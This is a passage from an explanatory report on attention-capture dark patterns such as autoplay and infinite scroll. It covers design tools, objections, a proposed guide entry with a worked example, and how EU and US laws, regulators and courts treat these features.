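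The results for privacy are less encouraging. Mildner and colleagues cite a review of 10,000 websites in which only 11.6 per cent met European law's minimum requirements for consent. *Privacy Starts with UI* (2026) still reports manipulative consent banners on more than half of popular websites, and suggests that designers under pressure to raise engagement or collect data may come to treat such designs as normal. Researchers had named these patterns and lawmakers had set rules for them, but this evidently wasn't enough to stop many companies from using them. We can't tell how much worse the banners would have been without the names.

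Auditors can use the names as a checklist, as the 2023 typology recommends. Caragay and colleagues object that a list of bad patterns is never complete, so a product that avoids every pattern on it may still be unacceptable. Such a list also doesn't tell designers what to build instead.

Politecnico di Torino's *The Digital Attention Heuristics* partly answers this criticism with eight positive principles drawn from 55 papers. An online tool turns them into questions, such as whether an interface has break reminders or natural stopping cues. The evaluator rates how serious each problem is, adds notes and screenshots, and exports a report. A second person can then check the evaluator's judgement more easily, but only user testing can show whether fixing the problems helps users.

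Software can also apply the checklist while a product is still being designed. *Digital Wellbeing by Design* (Monge Roffarello, De Russis and Pellegrino, 2025) presents a plugin for the design program Figma that uses a language model to find attention-capture patterns and suggest alternatives, such as numbered pages instead of infinite scroll. Four experts found its output generally accurate and helpful, but they wanted to know the context of each design and warned that some alternatives could capture more attention or lose their effect as people got used to them. Fifteen professional designers then tried the plugin on ready-made mock-ups and also found it helpful, but said some suggestions might conflict with their companies' engagement goals.

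A pattern's name can also suggest what to test. "Neverending Autoplay" implies that an end would help, so a company could compare endless autoplay with a version that stops after an hour. The typology cites Instagram, which tried removing like counts in several countries to make the app feel less competitive. But researchers could have chosen autoplay for the Netflix experiment without having a name for the pattern.

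Self-control tools can target a named pattern instead of total screen time. The browser extension Unhook hides YouTube's recommendations. Monge Roffarello and colleagues propose going further, with a screen that lists an app's patterns when the app opens or a signal that appears during heavy scrolling. People rated SwitchTube's Focus mode above the version with endless recommendations, which is encouraging evidence for removing particular features. But many people stop using self-control tools, and the tools help only those who install them.

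Naming specific dark patterns helps people write specific rules. A company would know which screen to change under a law about videos that start without a tap, but not under a law against "addictive apps". Lukoff and colleagues also give designers a selfish reason to help with the wording, since others may impose stricter standards if the profession sets none of its own.

### Objections and replies

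**Platforms profit from the harm.** A designer who understands Neverending Autoplay may still have a manager who wants longer sessions. The designers who tried the Figma plugin expected this conflict, and TikTok wrote in its own documents that the goal of a screen-time tool was "not to reduce the time spent". On this view, a shared vocabulary gives companies a more sophisticated way to describe what they already planned to do.

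One reply is that respecting people's attention could eventually pay off for platforms. Monge Roffarello and colleagues suggest that it may lower engagement and profits at first but make users more loyal. Lukoff and colleagues cite Apple, which uses privacy as a selling point. The comparison is weak because Apple earns most of its money from devices, so it can protect privacy without giving up its main income. A platform that sells advertising loses money when people watch less, unless they stay loyal long enough to make up for it.

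A better reply is to change the incentive. *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (2025) argues for a Pigouvian tax on attention capture, which would make businesses pay for the costs they impose on others. The hard part is deciding what to tax. A tax on every minute of viewing would fall equally on a cookery course and a feed of random clips. A tax on regretted minutes would be fairer, but it would depend on surveys that companies would have a strong reason to influence. Tax officials could much more easily check for a named feature, such as autoplay that is on by default. The objection is right that names alone won't change much, but a tax or a law would probably need them.

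**Companies could argue every case.** If autoplay is harmful only in some situations, a company can always claim that its users are in the others. A regulator would have to show harm for each app, device and type of visit, and the company could then change the feature and restart the argument. Case-by-case judgement is better suited to an ethics review of one product than to supervising thousands.

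Regulators can reduce this problem by deciding in advance who has to prove what. For example, a rule could require autoplay to be off by default unless the company shows that most users of a particular service, such as a music app, are better off with it on. This is reasonable because the company has the data. Bans need interpretation too. Microsoft's original "infinite" scroll ended after 1,000 images, so a ban on feeds with no end would have allowed it. Caragay and colleagues add that broad rules are unfair to companies that have avoided every known dark pattern and still can't tell whether someone will sue them.

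**Children can't be left to manage settings.** *Available but Not Usable* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the shortest routes to six privacy and safety settings with the routes 11 teenagers took. An expert could set a daily limit on TikTok in eight taps and set up YouTube's equivalent in four. One teenager looked through three wrong menus on TikTok before asking for help. Another couldn't find "screen time" on YouTube because the setting was called "Remind me to take a break". Fully adjusting Instagram's notifications took even the experts 83 taps across 22 screens.

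In a small sample, Dong and colleagues found that most attempts took more effort than the shortest route required. They also cite research showing that people often postpone, delete or get around the limits they set, so a 14-year-old who finds the right menu may still be scrolling at midnight.

A child may never have seen the settings page, which is a strong objection to relying on off switches. Careful use can still account for this by treating a child viewer as a reason for extra care. The case against banning features is also much weaker for children, because it rests largely on adults who knowingly let an app take over for the evening. However, stronger protection for minors requires platforms to find out users' ages, and it could limit teenagers' use of videos to relax and learn.

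**The recommender, rather than autoplay, may be the cause.** In the YouTube survey, people mentioned recommendations four times as often as autoplay. If the suggestions are tempting enough, a viewer without autoplay will tap the next one. People could then lose just as much sleep even if a regulator made every platform add an autoplay switch.

An experiment could separate the effects of autoplay and personalisation by testing four groups, one for each combination of autoplay on or off and personalised or general recommendations. Suppose people with personalised recommendations regret 20 minutes per visit with autoplay and 12 without it, while people with general recommendations regret 8 and 6. Turning off autoplay would then reduce regretted time by eight minutes with personalised recommendations but only two with general ones. Autoplay would matter mostly when recommendations are personalised,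 and changing either feature would help.

Vocabularies that include recommendations already allow for careful use. Finding a remedy is harder, because the same ranking that keeps a viewer awake also helps her find a recipe she wants. Lukoff and colleagues propose that a system decide when to recommend anything before deciding which videos to recommend. It might recommend nothing at two in the morning, or after a viewer has passed her own 30-minute limit for entertainment. An auditor can check this without access to the ranking formula.

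### Responses from mild to strict

*No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* uses an existing division of policies into those that inform people, those that guide them and those that restrict companies. For infinite scroll, a government could require information about its effects, give users the right to switch it off and make "off" the default, or ban it. The table divides these options more finely, from least to most restrictive.

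| Response | What changes | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The platform explains the feature and its effects | Viewers misunderstand the feature, and an explanation changes what they do |
| Off switch | Viewers can turn the feature off | Some viewers want it off, and they can find the switch in a usability test |
| Off by default | Viewers have to turn the feature on | Many who never chose the setting regret the extra viewing, and those who want the feature can easily restore it |
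| Restored stopping cue | The feature pauses at a set point for everyone who uses it | A randomised trial finds less regret and little loss of welcome viewing |
| Limits for minors | Minors can't use the feature, or can't use it at certain times | Minors suffer more harm, or voluntary controls fail them, and the limit works in practice |
| Ban for all | No one can use the feature | Harm is widespread and serious, substitutes provide most of the benefit, and milder measures fail |

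The order is only approximate. A pause after every short video might annoy adults more than a default setting they have to change once. Regulators also don't have to try the responses in order. If a feature seriously harms children, it would be wrong to spend years testing explanations first.

Disclosure is the easiest response to justify, but it probably achieves the least. *Listening to the Voices* (2024) notes that people have repeatedly struggled to recognise dark patterns even after researchers told them about such patterns.

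An off switch should count only if viewers can find it, so the auditor should test whether they can, as well as whether the feature stays off. Dong and colleagues' "wayfinding audit" tests whether viewers can find the switch by comparing an expert's shortest route with the attempts of the people the setting is meant to protect.

The existing evidence is strong enough to support turning next-video autoplay off by default. Autoplay lengthened sessions in the Netflix experiment, and anyone who wants it can turn it back on. About half the participants planned to do so, which is a good reason to keep the option. Some people who would like autoplay will never turn it on, but they lose only a convenience. Banning autoplay for adults would need much better evidence, especially about how many of the extra minutes people regret and whether playlists would satisfy those who miss it.

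Researchers know less about what happens when a feed has an end. It would make sense to test a stopping cue before requiring one on every platform.

### A guide entry for infinite scroll

The entry below applies the idea of examples and counterexamples to infinite scroll in a short-video feed such as TikTok or YouTube Shorts.

| Part of the entry | Infinite scroll in a short-video feed |
|---|---|
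| Problem | Every swipe brings up another video, so the viewer has to decide when to stop while she is absorbed in the feed |
| Harmful example | At eleven at night, a viewer opens the app to see one clip. She is still swiping at one, and the next morning she wishes she had slept |
| Acceptable counterexample | A viewer wants some entertainment on a 20-minute train journey. She stops when the train arrives and is glad she watched |
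| Questions to ask | What did the viewer come for? Does anything in the feed, or in her surroundings, give her a reason to stop? Can she set an end in advance? Is she under 18? Does she regret the time the next day? |
| Proportionate remedy | The feed stops after 20 videos at a still page, with equally prominent buttons for continuing and closing the app. Adults can change the number or turn the stop off. Minors can't turn it off at night |

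The software is the same in both examples. The passenger has a stopping cue because her train arrives, but nothing interrupts the late-night viewer until she is exhausted. This difference is more useful to an auditor than a counterexample about "good" videos, because an auditor can look for a stopping cue without judging anyone's taste.

The remedy restores a cue without changing the videos. With 30-second videos, the passenger sees the still page after ten minutes and can continue with one tap. Gomes and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for endless comments, which is to show a limited number and a button to load more.

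Even a cue that most people ignore could make a large difference. In the earlier example, a viewer with a 0.5 per cent chance of stopping after each video watches 200 videos on average, or 100 minutes. She watches an average of 19.1 videos from each batch of 20 and has a 90.5 per cent chance of getting through the whole batch. Suppose she then has a 10 per cent chance of closing the app at the still page. The expected number of videos, *E*, satisfies

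*E* = 19.1 + 0.905 × 0.9 × *E*

which gives about 103 videos, or 51 minutes. The average visit is nearly halved, though she taps "continue" nine times out of ten. The 10 per cent is a guess, and it might fall as she gets used to the page.

A more sophisticated remedy would interrupt viewers only when they seem to be drifting. *Towards a Humanized Social-Media Ecosystem* (2025) proposes software that looks for signs such as fast swiping, repeated topics and late hours. In its imagined example, a woman called Aisha has watched travel videos for nine minutes when a card suggests that she save her favourites and take a break, and she taps "Save & close". Such software would bother the train passenger less often than a fixed stop, but it would have to monitor people more closely and could misread them. A stop after 20 videos doesn't require guessing anyone's state of mind, and an outside auditor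 can check it by counting.

Before requiring the stop, a regulator could have a platform test it on randomly chosen adult accounts. Some people would get batches of 20 videos and others batches of 60, and the platform would measure regret as well as viewing time. If nearly everyone taps "continue" and regrets just as much, the guide needs a different remedy, perhaps asking people before the first video plays how long they want to stay. If regret falls equally in both groups, the longer batches are better because they interrupt people less.

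## How laws use these terms: bans, defaults, off switches and lawsuits

Lawmakers rarely use researchers' definitions of attention-capture dark patterns. Some laws name a feature, such as autoplay. Others describe an effect on people, such as compulsive use, or the data a company uses to fill a feed. A company can keep any feature that the wording doesn't cover. An auditor may therefore show that a feature keeps viewers watching for hours they regret, yet find that no law covers it or that the law protects only children.

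### The SMART Act: a ban by name

US Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Social Media Addiction Reduction Technology Act, or SMART Act, in July 2019. It would have banned social media companies from using infinite scroll and autoplay for all users, including adults, with exceptions such as music playlists. It would also have limited each user to 30 minutes a day on a platform. Users could have raised or removed the limit, but it would have returned every month. Congress never voted on the bill.

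The SMART Act would also have closed the loophole of a very long feed that does eventually end. It would have barred a feed from loading more than a typical user scrolls through in three minutes unless the user asked for more. For 30-second videos, the limit would have been about six. Regulators would have had to work out how fast a typical user scrolls, but they would not have had to prove that anyone regretted the time they spent watching.

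The exception for playlists was sensible, since nobody in the 2021 YouTube survey complained about them. But the bill would have treated someone watching to relax the same as someone who only wanted a recipe. No other measure described below bans autoplay for adults.

### TikTok and the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does not contain the term "addictive design", according to *Addictive design on online platforms*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026). The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create, including those to minors and to users' physical and mental wellbeing (Article 34), and to reduce them effectively (Article 35). An endless feed is therefore not unlawful in itself, but a platform can break the law by running one without properly assessing or reducing its risks.

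The European Commission opened an investigation into TikTok in February 2024 and, in preliminary findings published on 6 February 2026, objected to its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system. According to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA* (2026), the Commission argued that TikTok "rewards" users with new content, which increases the urge to keep scrolling and may lead to compulsive behaviour and weaker self-control. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's view that the design could put people into "autopilot mode". This is close to the absorption the 2023 researchers had in mind when they made automation one of their criteria.

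The Commission also said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. These are better measures than total screen time, partly because people regret night-time visits more. But neither records what users intended, and someone who opens TikTok eight times a day may be answering messages.

The Commission wants TikTok to change the basic design of its service. For example, it suggests disabling features such as infinite scroll "over time", adding effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender. "Over time" could mean that TikTok should phase out infinite scroll, or that the feed should stop after someone has used it for a while. A still page after every 20 videos might satisfy the second reading but not the first.

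Negreiro and Anaç add that optional controls might not be enough. In TikTok's own test, its 60-minute prompt for teenagers hardly reduced average use, which supports this view.

A TikTok spokesperson told Stokel-Walker that the findings were "a categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and that the company would challenge them. TikTok can inspect the Commission's files and reply in writing before any final decision. Cecilia Isola, a legal researcher, told Stokel-Walker that appeals in earlier cases had taken a year or more.

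The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, but estimates of that turnover vary widely. Negreiro and Anaç put TikTok's 2025 turnover at over €30 billion, which would make the maximum about €1.8 billion. Stokel-Walker uses the turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, which reportedly hoped to reach $186 billion. On that basis, the maximum would be about $11 billion.

### Meta and autoplay by default

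In July 2026 the Commission made similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram. *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission told Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default. Meta could face a fine of up to about $12 billion, based on its 2025 turnover of roughly $201 billion.

The Commission's findings on autoplay and infinite scroll were preliminary and concerned two particular services, so the article's headline goes too far in saying that the EU considers these features illegal. Even if the Commission confirms the findings, another platform could try to show that it runs autoplay with enough safeguards.

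Turning the features off by default is also a milder remedy than a ban. People who enjoy autoplay could turn it back on, as about half of those who lost it in the Netflix experiment planned to do. It is harder to picture infinite scroll being off by default, because platforms have rarely let people turn it off. Meta might have to build a feed with pages or a "show more" button.

### TikTok's feed and what it shows

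The Commission's November 2026 finding against TikTok concerned what people see as well as how long they stay. The Commission said TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the risk of "rabbit holes" in the For You feed, particularly for young users and vulnerable adults who repeatedly see content that can damage their mental health. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) cites Amnesty International research in which a child's account went in under an hour from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some of which included suicidal thoughts.

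TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gave users "direct and intuitive control" over what they saw. Kaplan and colleagues' tests only partly support this, because the most effective control was hard to find.

Dittmer criticises the DSA for being slow and for relying on platforms' own risk reports. Regulators have to prove that a company has broken the law without clear standards for what it should have done. She wants binding design standards, including an end to infinite scroll and autoplay, and a requirement that companies prove their products are safe. This would speed up enforcement. Writing the standards would be the hardest part, because a rule about repeated sad videos might also keep a grieving teenager from finding support.

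### Does YouTube face a similar case in Europe?

YouTube is large enough to come under the same DSA rules. In October 2024 the Commission asked YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat for information about their recommender systems, which is not an accusation that they broke the rules. Negreiro and Anaç's May 2026 briefing mentions investigations of TikTok, Meta and Shein. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) lists DSA actions against Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and four pornography platforms to protect minors. Neither source lists an investigation or action against YouTube, and the findings on addictive design concern only TikTok and Meta.

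Much of the reasoning could apply to YouTube, especially to Shorts, where people swipe through an endless supply of recommended videos. YouTube would have a better defence for its next-video autoplay, which is off by default for users aged 13 to 17. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend this default for features that can contribute to excessive use. A case against YouTube would therefore probably be stronger if it focused on recommendations and Shorts.

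### The KIDS Act: compulsive or excessive use by minors

In August 2025, Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* noted that "addictive designs" had no official legal definition. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) identifies two later European Commission proposals as the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions, which set out what people and companies must do.

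The first, the EU KIDS Act, appeared in September 2026. Under Article 9, as Galissaire describes it, companies must not design or run social media and video-sharing platforms in ways "intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors". The article covers:

- autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks
- notifications meant to bring minors back
- rewards for posting or livestreaming
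- pressure to return regularly or lose benefits

The last of these closely resembles Playing by Appointment, a pattern researchers first described in games. The lawmakers therefore included some specific patterns but define the whole category by its effect on use.

The phrase "intended or likely" gives regulators two ways to prove a breach. They can find a document in which managers say they want teenagers to stay up later, or show that the design is likely to have that effect, even if no one intended it. An outside auditor could help with the second, for example by running a trial in which only some teenagers' feeds pause.

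It is less clear whether Article 9 bans the features. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, writes that the KIDS Act prohibits them for children. But the phrase "without meaningful breaks" suggests that a feed with an adequate stopping cue might be lawful. A three-second pause would hardly count as meaningful, but a still page with an equally prominent "close" button might. The regulator could settle this by testing which breaks help teenagers stop when they planned to.

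These protections would apply unless the company has checked that the user is over 18. An adult who refuses an age check would get the version for minors, which some adults might prefer. The proposal also adds age limits. Children under 13 generally could not have their own accounts, and 13- and 14-year-olds would need a restricted account supervised by a parent. From age 15, teenagers could open accounts without permission. Existing DSA authorities would enforce the rules for social media and video platforms.

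### The Digital Fairness Act: a blacklist and an off switch

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, COM(2026) 1100, on 11 November 2026. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It treats deceptive designs much more strictly than features that tempt people to stay.

According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10(1) would prohibit interfaces that work "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort consumers' economic behaviour. The DSA already has a similar rule, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that existing consumer law covers. The new rule would apply to any business with an online interface.

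An annex would also ban particular designs in all circumstances. A leaked draft lists ten, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). They include false claims that stock is low, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Regulators would only have to show that a notification was fake, not that it harmed anyone. The Commission could extend the list without a new law.

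*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that Article 17 names autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI as features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Companies would mostly have to let people turn these features off. Stanciuc summarises the rule as covering features "designed, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage compulsive use". The Commission could add more features later.

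The words "reasonably foreseen" make it difficult for a company to plead ignorance of effects that its own tests showed. For example, a platform might test a shorter countdown and find that people watch for longer late at night and report more regret the next day. But if such findings can be used against companies, they have a reason not to measure regret, so regulators should also ask what a careful company would have tested.

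The off switch might change little on YouTube at first, because next-video autoplay already has one. The rule could make more difference to infinite scroll, which rarely has an off switch. It could also matter for Netflix, which the DSA's rules for online platforms don't cover because it doesn't host videos that users upload. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) lists streaming services among those the new act would cover.

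Breaking the rules in the act's digital fairness chapter would automatically count as an unfair practice, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover in the largest cross-border cases. The rules would apply 12 months after the act entered into force. As of November 2026, neither the European Parliament nor the member states had taken a position on the act.

### Watching another video as a consumer decision

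Consumer law grew up around purchases, but it can also apply to someone who watches another free video. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that Article 3(3) of the Act clarifies this by treating continued use of a service as a "transactional decision". The paper describes the clause as consolidating how lawyers already interpreted the 2005 directive.

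That directive defines material distortion as appreciably impairing a consumer's ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes a transactional decision she would not otherwise have made. If the new act keeps this meaning, a case against autoplay would have to show that:

1. Watching the next video is a transactional decision.
2. Without autoplay, she would have stopped.
3. Autoplay appreciably impaired her ability to make an informed decision about it.

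The clause settles the first point. A randomised trial could provide evidence for the second, as the Netflix experiment did. The third is the hardest to prove. A company could say that a viewer who sees the title, a countdown and a Cancel button has all the information she needs. A regulator could reply that she may be too absorbed to use it, but would then need evidence of that.

Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether some features in Article 17 might be unlawful under the general rules even if people can turn them off. She wants lawmakers to say so explicitly, because a company could otherwise cite its off switch as a defence against a charge of manipulation. The answer matters most to people who know about the switch but are too tired or absorbed to look for it.

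### Who has to find the switch

Critics of the off switch say it leaves the work to users. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, reports that the Commission considered requiring platforms to disable attention-maximising features by default for everyone, but its impact assessment rejected this, partly over concerns about disrupting business models and consumers' experience. She argues that enjoying a service doesn't mean agreeing to be kept there longer than one intended.

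Several members of the European Parliament made the same complaint. Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian social democrat, said that hiding a switch in the settings put all the responsibility on users. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens, called the choice a "historic mistake". According to Ströbele Romero, van Sparrentak also predicted a new version of the cookie banner that would make people accept or reject addictive features whenever they opened a website or app.

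Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, replied that many adults like these features, such as streaks in exercise and language-learning apps, and should be able to choose. She also said that the switch would have to be "very visible".

People may want streaks in a language app because streaks usually support the goal they opened the app with. That is little evidence that people want autoplay on a video platform, since someone who has finished watching a recipe may have no further goal for the next video to serve.

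Even with a visible switch, many people would keep a setting they dislike. All participants in the Netflix experiment had left autoplay on, but most disagreed that they liked it, so leaving a feature on is weak evidence that someone likes it.

Domínguez de Olazábal also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58 per cent of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted consumers to have to opt in. This figure excludes people who opposed action. If 70 per cent of respondents supported action, for example, 58 per cent of them would be 41 per cent of all respondents. People who answer consultations aren't a random sample, so the Netflix experiment is better evidence about defaults.

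The comparison with cookie banners is partly fair, since manipulative banners are still common despite years of rules on consent. But Article 29 of the Digital Fairness Act would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the act's digital fairness rules. A company that offered an off switch but moved it every month, or kept asking people to turn autoplay back on, would probably breach that article, though regulators would still have to check thousands of services.

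The policy could have been stricter. Before the proposal appeared, Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Plans New Rules Targeting Addictive Design on TikTok, Meta* reported that the act would ban addictive features along with manipulative practices. DSA Observatory (2026), which studies the enforcement of EU platform law, saw the act as an opportunity to blacklist unacceptable addictive designs as well as deceptive ones. Euronews' *Dutch MP proposes ban on digital's 'harmful addictive design features'* (2026) reports that a Dutch member of parliament has proposed going further than the Commission, with a law against harmful addictive features on all digital platforms.

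If the Commission confirms its findings against Meta, the EU could have two standards for autoplay. Facebook and Instagram would have to turn it off by default because of the risks on those services, while a smaller app or a streaming service could leave it on and let users turn it off. A stricter rule for larger platforms is defensible because they affect more people and can afford more testing, but a tired viewer on a small platform needs a stopping cue just as much.

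### What do "compulsive" and "excessive" mean?

Industry groups object that the terms are too vague to enforce. The day after the Digital Fairness Act appeared, the technology think tank ITIF (2026) said the act would lead to "arbitrary and inconsistent enforcement decisions". It argued that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission had confused addiction with attention. It also asked whether books and television are addictive too, if "excessive" use makes a feature addictive.

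ITIF is right that the proposal's key words need definitions. EU institutions describe the subject in several ways. *Addictive online design* (2026), a report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes designs "aimed at captivating attention and maximising user engagement". That description would include almost any successful entertainment app. Article 17 is narrower because it concerns features that encourage compulsive or excessive use.

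Negreiro and Anaç define excessive social media use as more than three hours a day, and report that people spend an average of 137 minutes a day on TikTok, which is below that threshold. Their definition would count someone who happily spends an afternoon on a cookery course as an excessive user, but not a cook who loses two hours after watching a ten-minute recipe.

It would be better to define "excessive" use as use that lasts longer than the person intended, in a way that she later regrets. Regulators could measure this with surveys and trials, without a medical diagnosis. This definition would also answer most of ITIF's question about books, because it would apply to a feature only if that feature caused the unwanted time.

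The objection that there is no medical diagnosis is weaker, since lost sleep and regretted time matter even without one. But lawmakers invited it by calling the category "addictive design".

The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission's consultation that new rules were unnecessary because existing EU law dealt with the problems. They are partly right, because the DSA covers manipulative interfaces and the risks of very large platforms. But TikTok is contesting the Commission's use of the DSA against its feed, and if it wins, the case for relying on existing law will be weaker.

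### California's definition: feeds built from past behaviour

California's SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, defines an "addictive feed" mainly by how a platform chooses the videos, so it doesn't have to decide how much use is excessive. *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the term refers to a personalised stream based on a user's past behaviour. Platforms may not show such a feed to a minor without a parent's verifiable consent. The law also turns personalisation off by default for minors and limits their default feed to an hour a day. By 2027, companies must assess whether each user is a minor.

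The statute exempts the next item in an existing series and media from creators the user has asked to follow. This fits Lukoff and colleagues' survey, in which people felt in control of subscriptions and playlists.

An auditor can check whether a feed uses past behaviour without asking anyone about regret. But the definition also covers helpful feeds, such as one that suggests algebra lessons because a student watched similar ones yesterday. It leaves out some features that keep people watching, too. A feed of the newest videos from channels that a teenager follows could scroll forever and start every video automatically without counting as an "addictive feed".

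Meta, TikTok and YouTube challenged the law, arguing that choosing what appears in a feed is speech protected by the First Amendment. They relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the US Supreme Court treated platforms' content moderation as protected expression. On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the contested provisions while the case continues.

Davila distinguished moderation from personalisation. A platform that bans posts about self-harm expresses a judgement about what people should see. A personalised feed, he wrote, is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". For example, a platform recommends cat videos because an algorithm predicts that someone will watch them, not because its directors want to promote them.

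The distinction is useful, but platforms don't only predict what people will watch. YouTube also decides how much weight to give satisfaction, and a company could describe that weighting as an editorial judgement about which videos are worthwhile. Its free-speech argument might become stronger the more it designed its feed to promote that judgement. By Davila's reasoning, a feed that only maximised viewing would have less protection.

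The word "mirror" could also give the wrong idea of the harm. If the feed reflected what people really wanted, there would be less reason to protect them from it. But Davila wrote of *perceived* interests, and predictions from past behaviour can be wrong about what someone wants on reflection.

Davila refused a preliminary injunction because the companies were unlikely to win their First Amendment challenge. The ruling was not a final judgment on the law. Stanciuc suggests that other states could use the same distinction in their own laws about feeds.

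### The Los Angeles verdict

Courts can also hold companies responsible without a specific law on addictive design. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million in damages. Negreiro and Anaç describe the verdict as the first in which a US jury found major social media companies liable for designing addictive platforms. TikTok was also a defendant but settled before the trial.

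Plaintiffs in these lawsuits blame features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. Jurors decide whether the company failed to take reasonable care and whether that failure was a substantial cause of the plaintiff's harm. They can find the company liable without deciding that every use of autoplay is harmful or how much of the harm autoplay caused. An auditor therefore can't cite such a verdict as proof that any one feature is an attention-capture dark pattern.

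The damages are tiny compared with the companies' revenue. YouTube took in more than $60 billion in 2025, or at least $6.8 million an hour, so the whole $6 million award was less than an hour of its revenue. The amount would matter more if other plaintiffs won similar cases, since a thousand awards of the same size would total $6 billion.

Negreiro and Anaç say that the decision "represents a precedent". The jury's verdict may influence settlements and product design, but it doesn't bind other courts. Another jury could decide that the same features did not cause a different teenager's depression. An appeal court's ruling on the law would have more effect on later cases.

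The verdict also did not specify any changes for YouTube to make. The company could turn off autoplay, add warnings, limit recommendations for teenagers or set aside money for future cases. A regulator can tell a company which feature to change, but a damages award mostly makes it more expensive to keep the current design.

### Why plaintiffs separate design from content

American plaintiffs have a legal reason to blame a platform's design rather than its videos. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects platforms from being treated as the publisher of what other people post. If a teenager sued YouTube over harm from a dieting video, YouTube could reply that someone else had made the video, but it couldn't say that about its countdown or notifications, which it designed itself.

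An earlier case, *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), shows how the argument works. Parents sued Snapchat's owner, Snap, after their sons died in a high-speed car crash. They said Snapchat's filter showing a user's speed encouraged dangerous driving. A federal appeals court allowed the claim because it concerned Snap's own product and did not depend on anything a user had posted.

Infinite scroll is harder to separate from content than a speed filter is. In November 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees many similar cases in federal court, ruled on each alleged defect separately. She allowed claims that platforms had failed to give users tools for limiting their own time. But she held that Section 230 blocked claims about feeds with no beginning or end, even when framed as product-design claims, because the remedy would have changed how the platforms published other people's posts.

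Design and content are also difficult to separate in practice. An endless feed of dull videos would keep few people awake, so the videos must be part of the reason people stay up watching. Comparing the same videos with and without autoplay would help separate the two, but it would not measure the harm from a feed that keeps recommending sadder videos to a sad teenager.

The Commission doesn't have to separate the design of a service from what it recommends, because the DSA covers risks to wellbeing from both. It could object to TikTok's infinite scroll in February and to its rabbit holes in November under the same law. Section 230 and the First Amendment would make the complaint about rabbit holes much harder to pursue in an American court.

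### Which instruments ban a feature?

The SMART Act would have banned autoplay and infinite scroll for everyone. The KIDS Act would ban them for minors, at least when these features lack meaningful breaks. SB 976 bans personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. The Digital Fairness Act would ban the deceptive designs on its blacklist, but for adults it would only identify autoplay and endless feeds as features that need an off switch.

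The DSA also flags features without banning them. It requires the largest platforms to assess and address the risks, although the Commission's demands could amount to a ban on one company's current design. A negligence verdict flags a design by making the company pay damages after someone has been hurt.

An auditor should therefore report whether a feature is an attention-capture dark pattern separately from whether it breaks a particular law. Late-night autoplay can meet the researchers' criteria even when the viewer is an adult with no legal right to a different default, while a 15-year-old may have no regrets about watching a personalised feed that breaks California's rules.

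| Instrument and status | What it targets | Whom it protects | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART Act, US, 2019: failed | Infinite scroll and autoplay, by name | All users of social media | Ban, with exceptions such as playlists; a daily limit that users could change |
| Digital Services Act: in force; findings against TikTok and Meta preliminary | Risks to wellbeing that a very large platform has not properly assessed or reduced | All users, with particular attention to minors and vulnerable adults | Flag: changes to the service, with fines of up to 6% of turnover |
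| KIDS Act, Article 9: proposed September 2026 | Design intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use | Minors | Ban, though feeds with meaningful breaks may be allowed |
| Digital Fairness Act, blacklist: proposed November 2026 | Listed deceptive designs, such as fake notifications | All consumers | Ban in all circumstances |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17: proposed November 2026 | Features designed or reasonably foreseen to encourage compulsive use | Consumers, including adults | Flag: an off switch |
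| California's SB 976: judge declined to block contested provisions, August 2026 | Personalised feeds based on past behaviour | Minors | Ban without parental consent; a default limit of one hour a day |
| Los Angeles verdict, March 2026: $6 million awarded | Negligent design and failure to warn | The plaintiff | Flag: damages, with no list of required changes |
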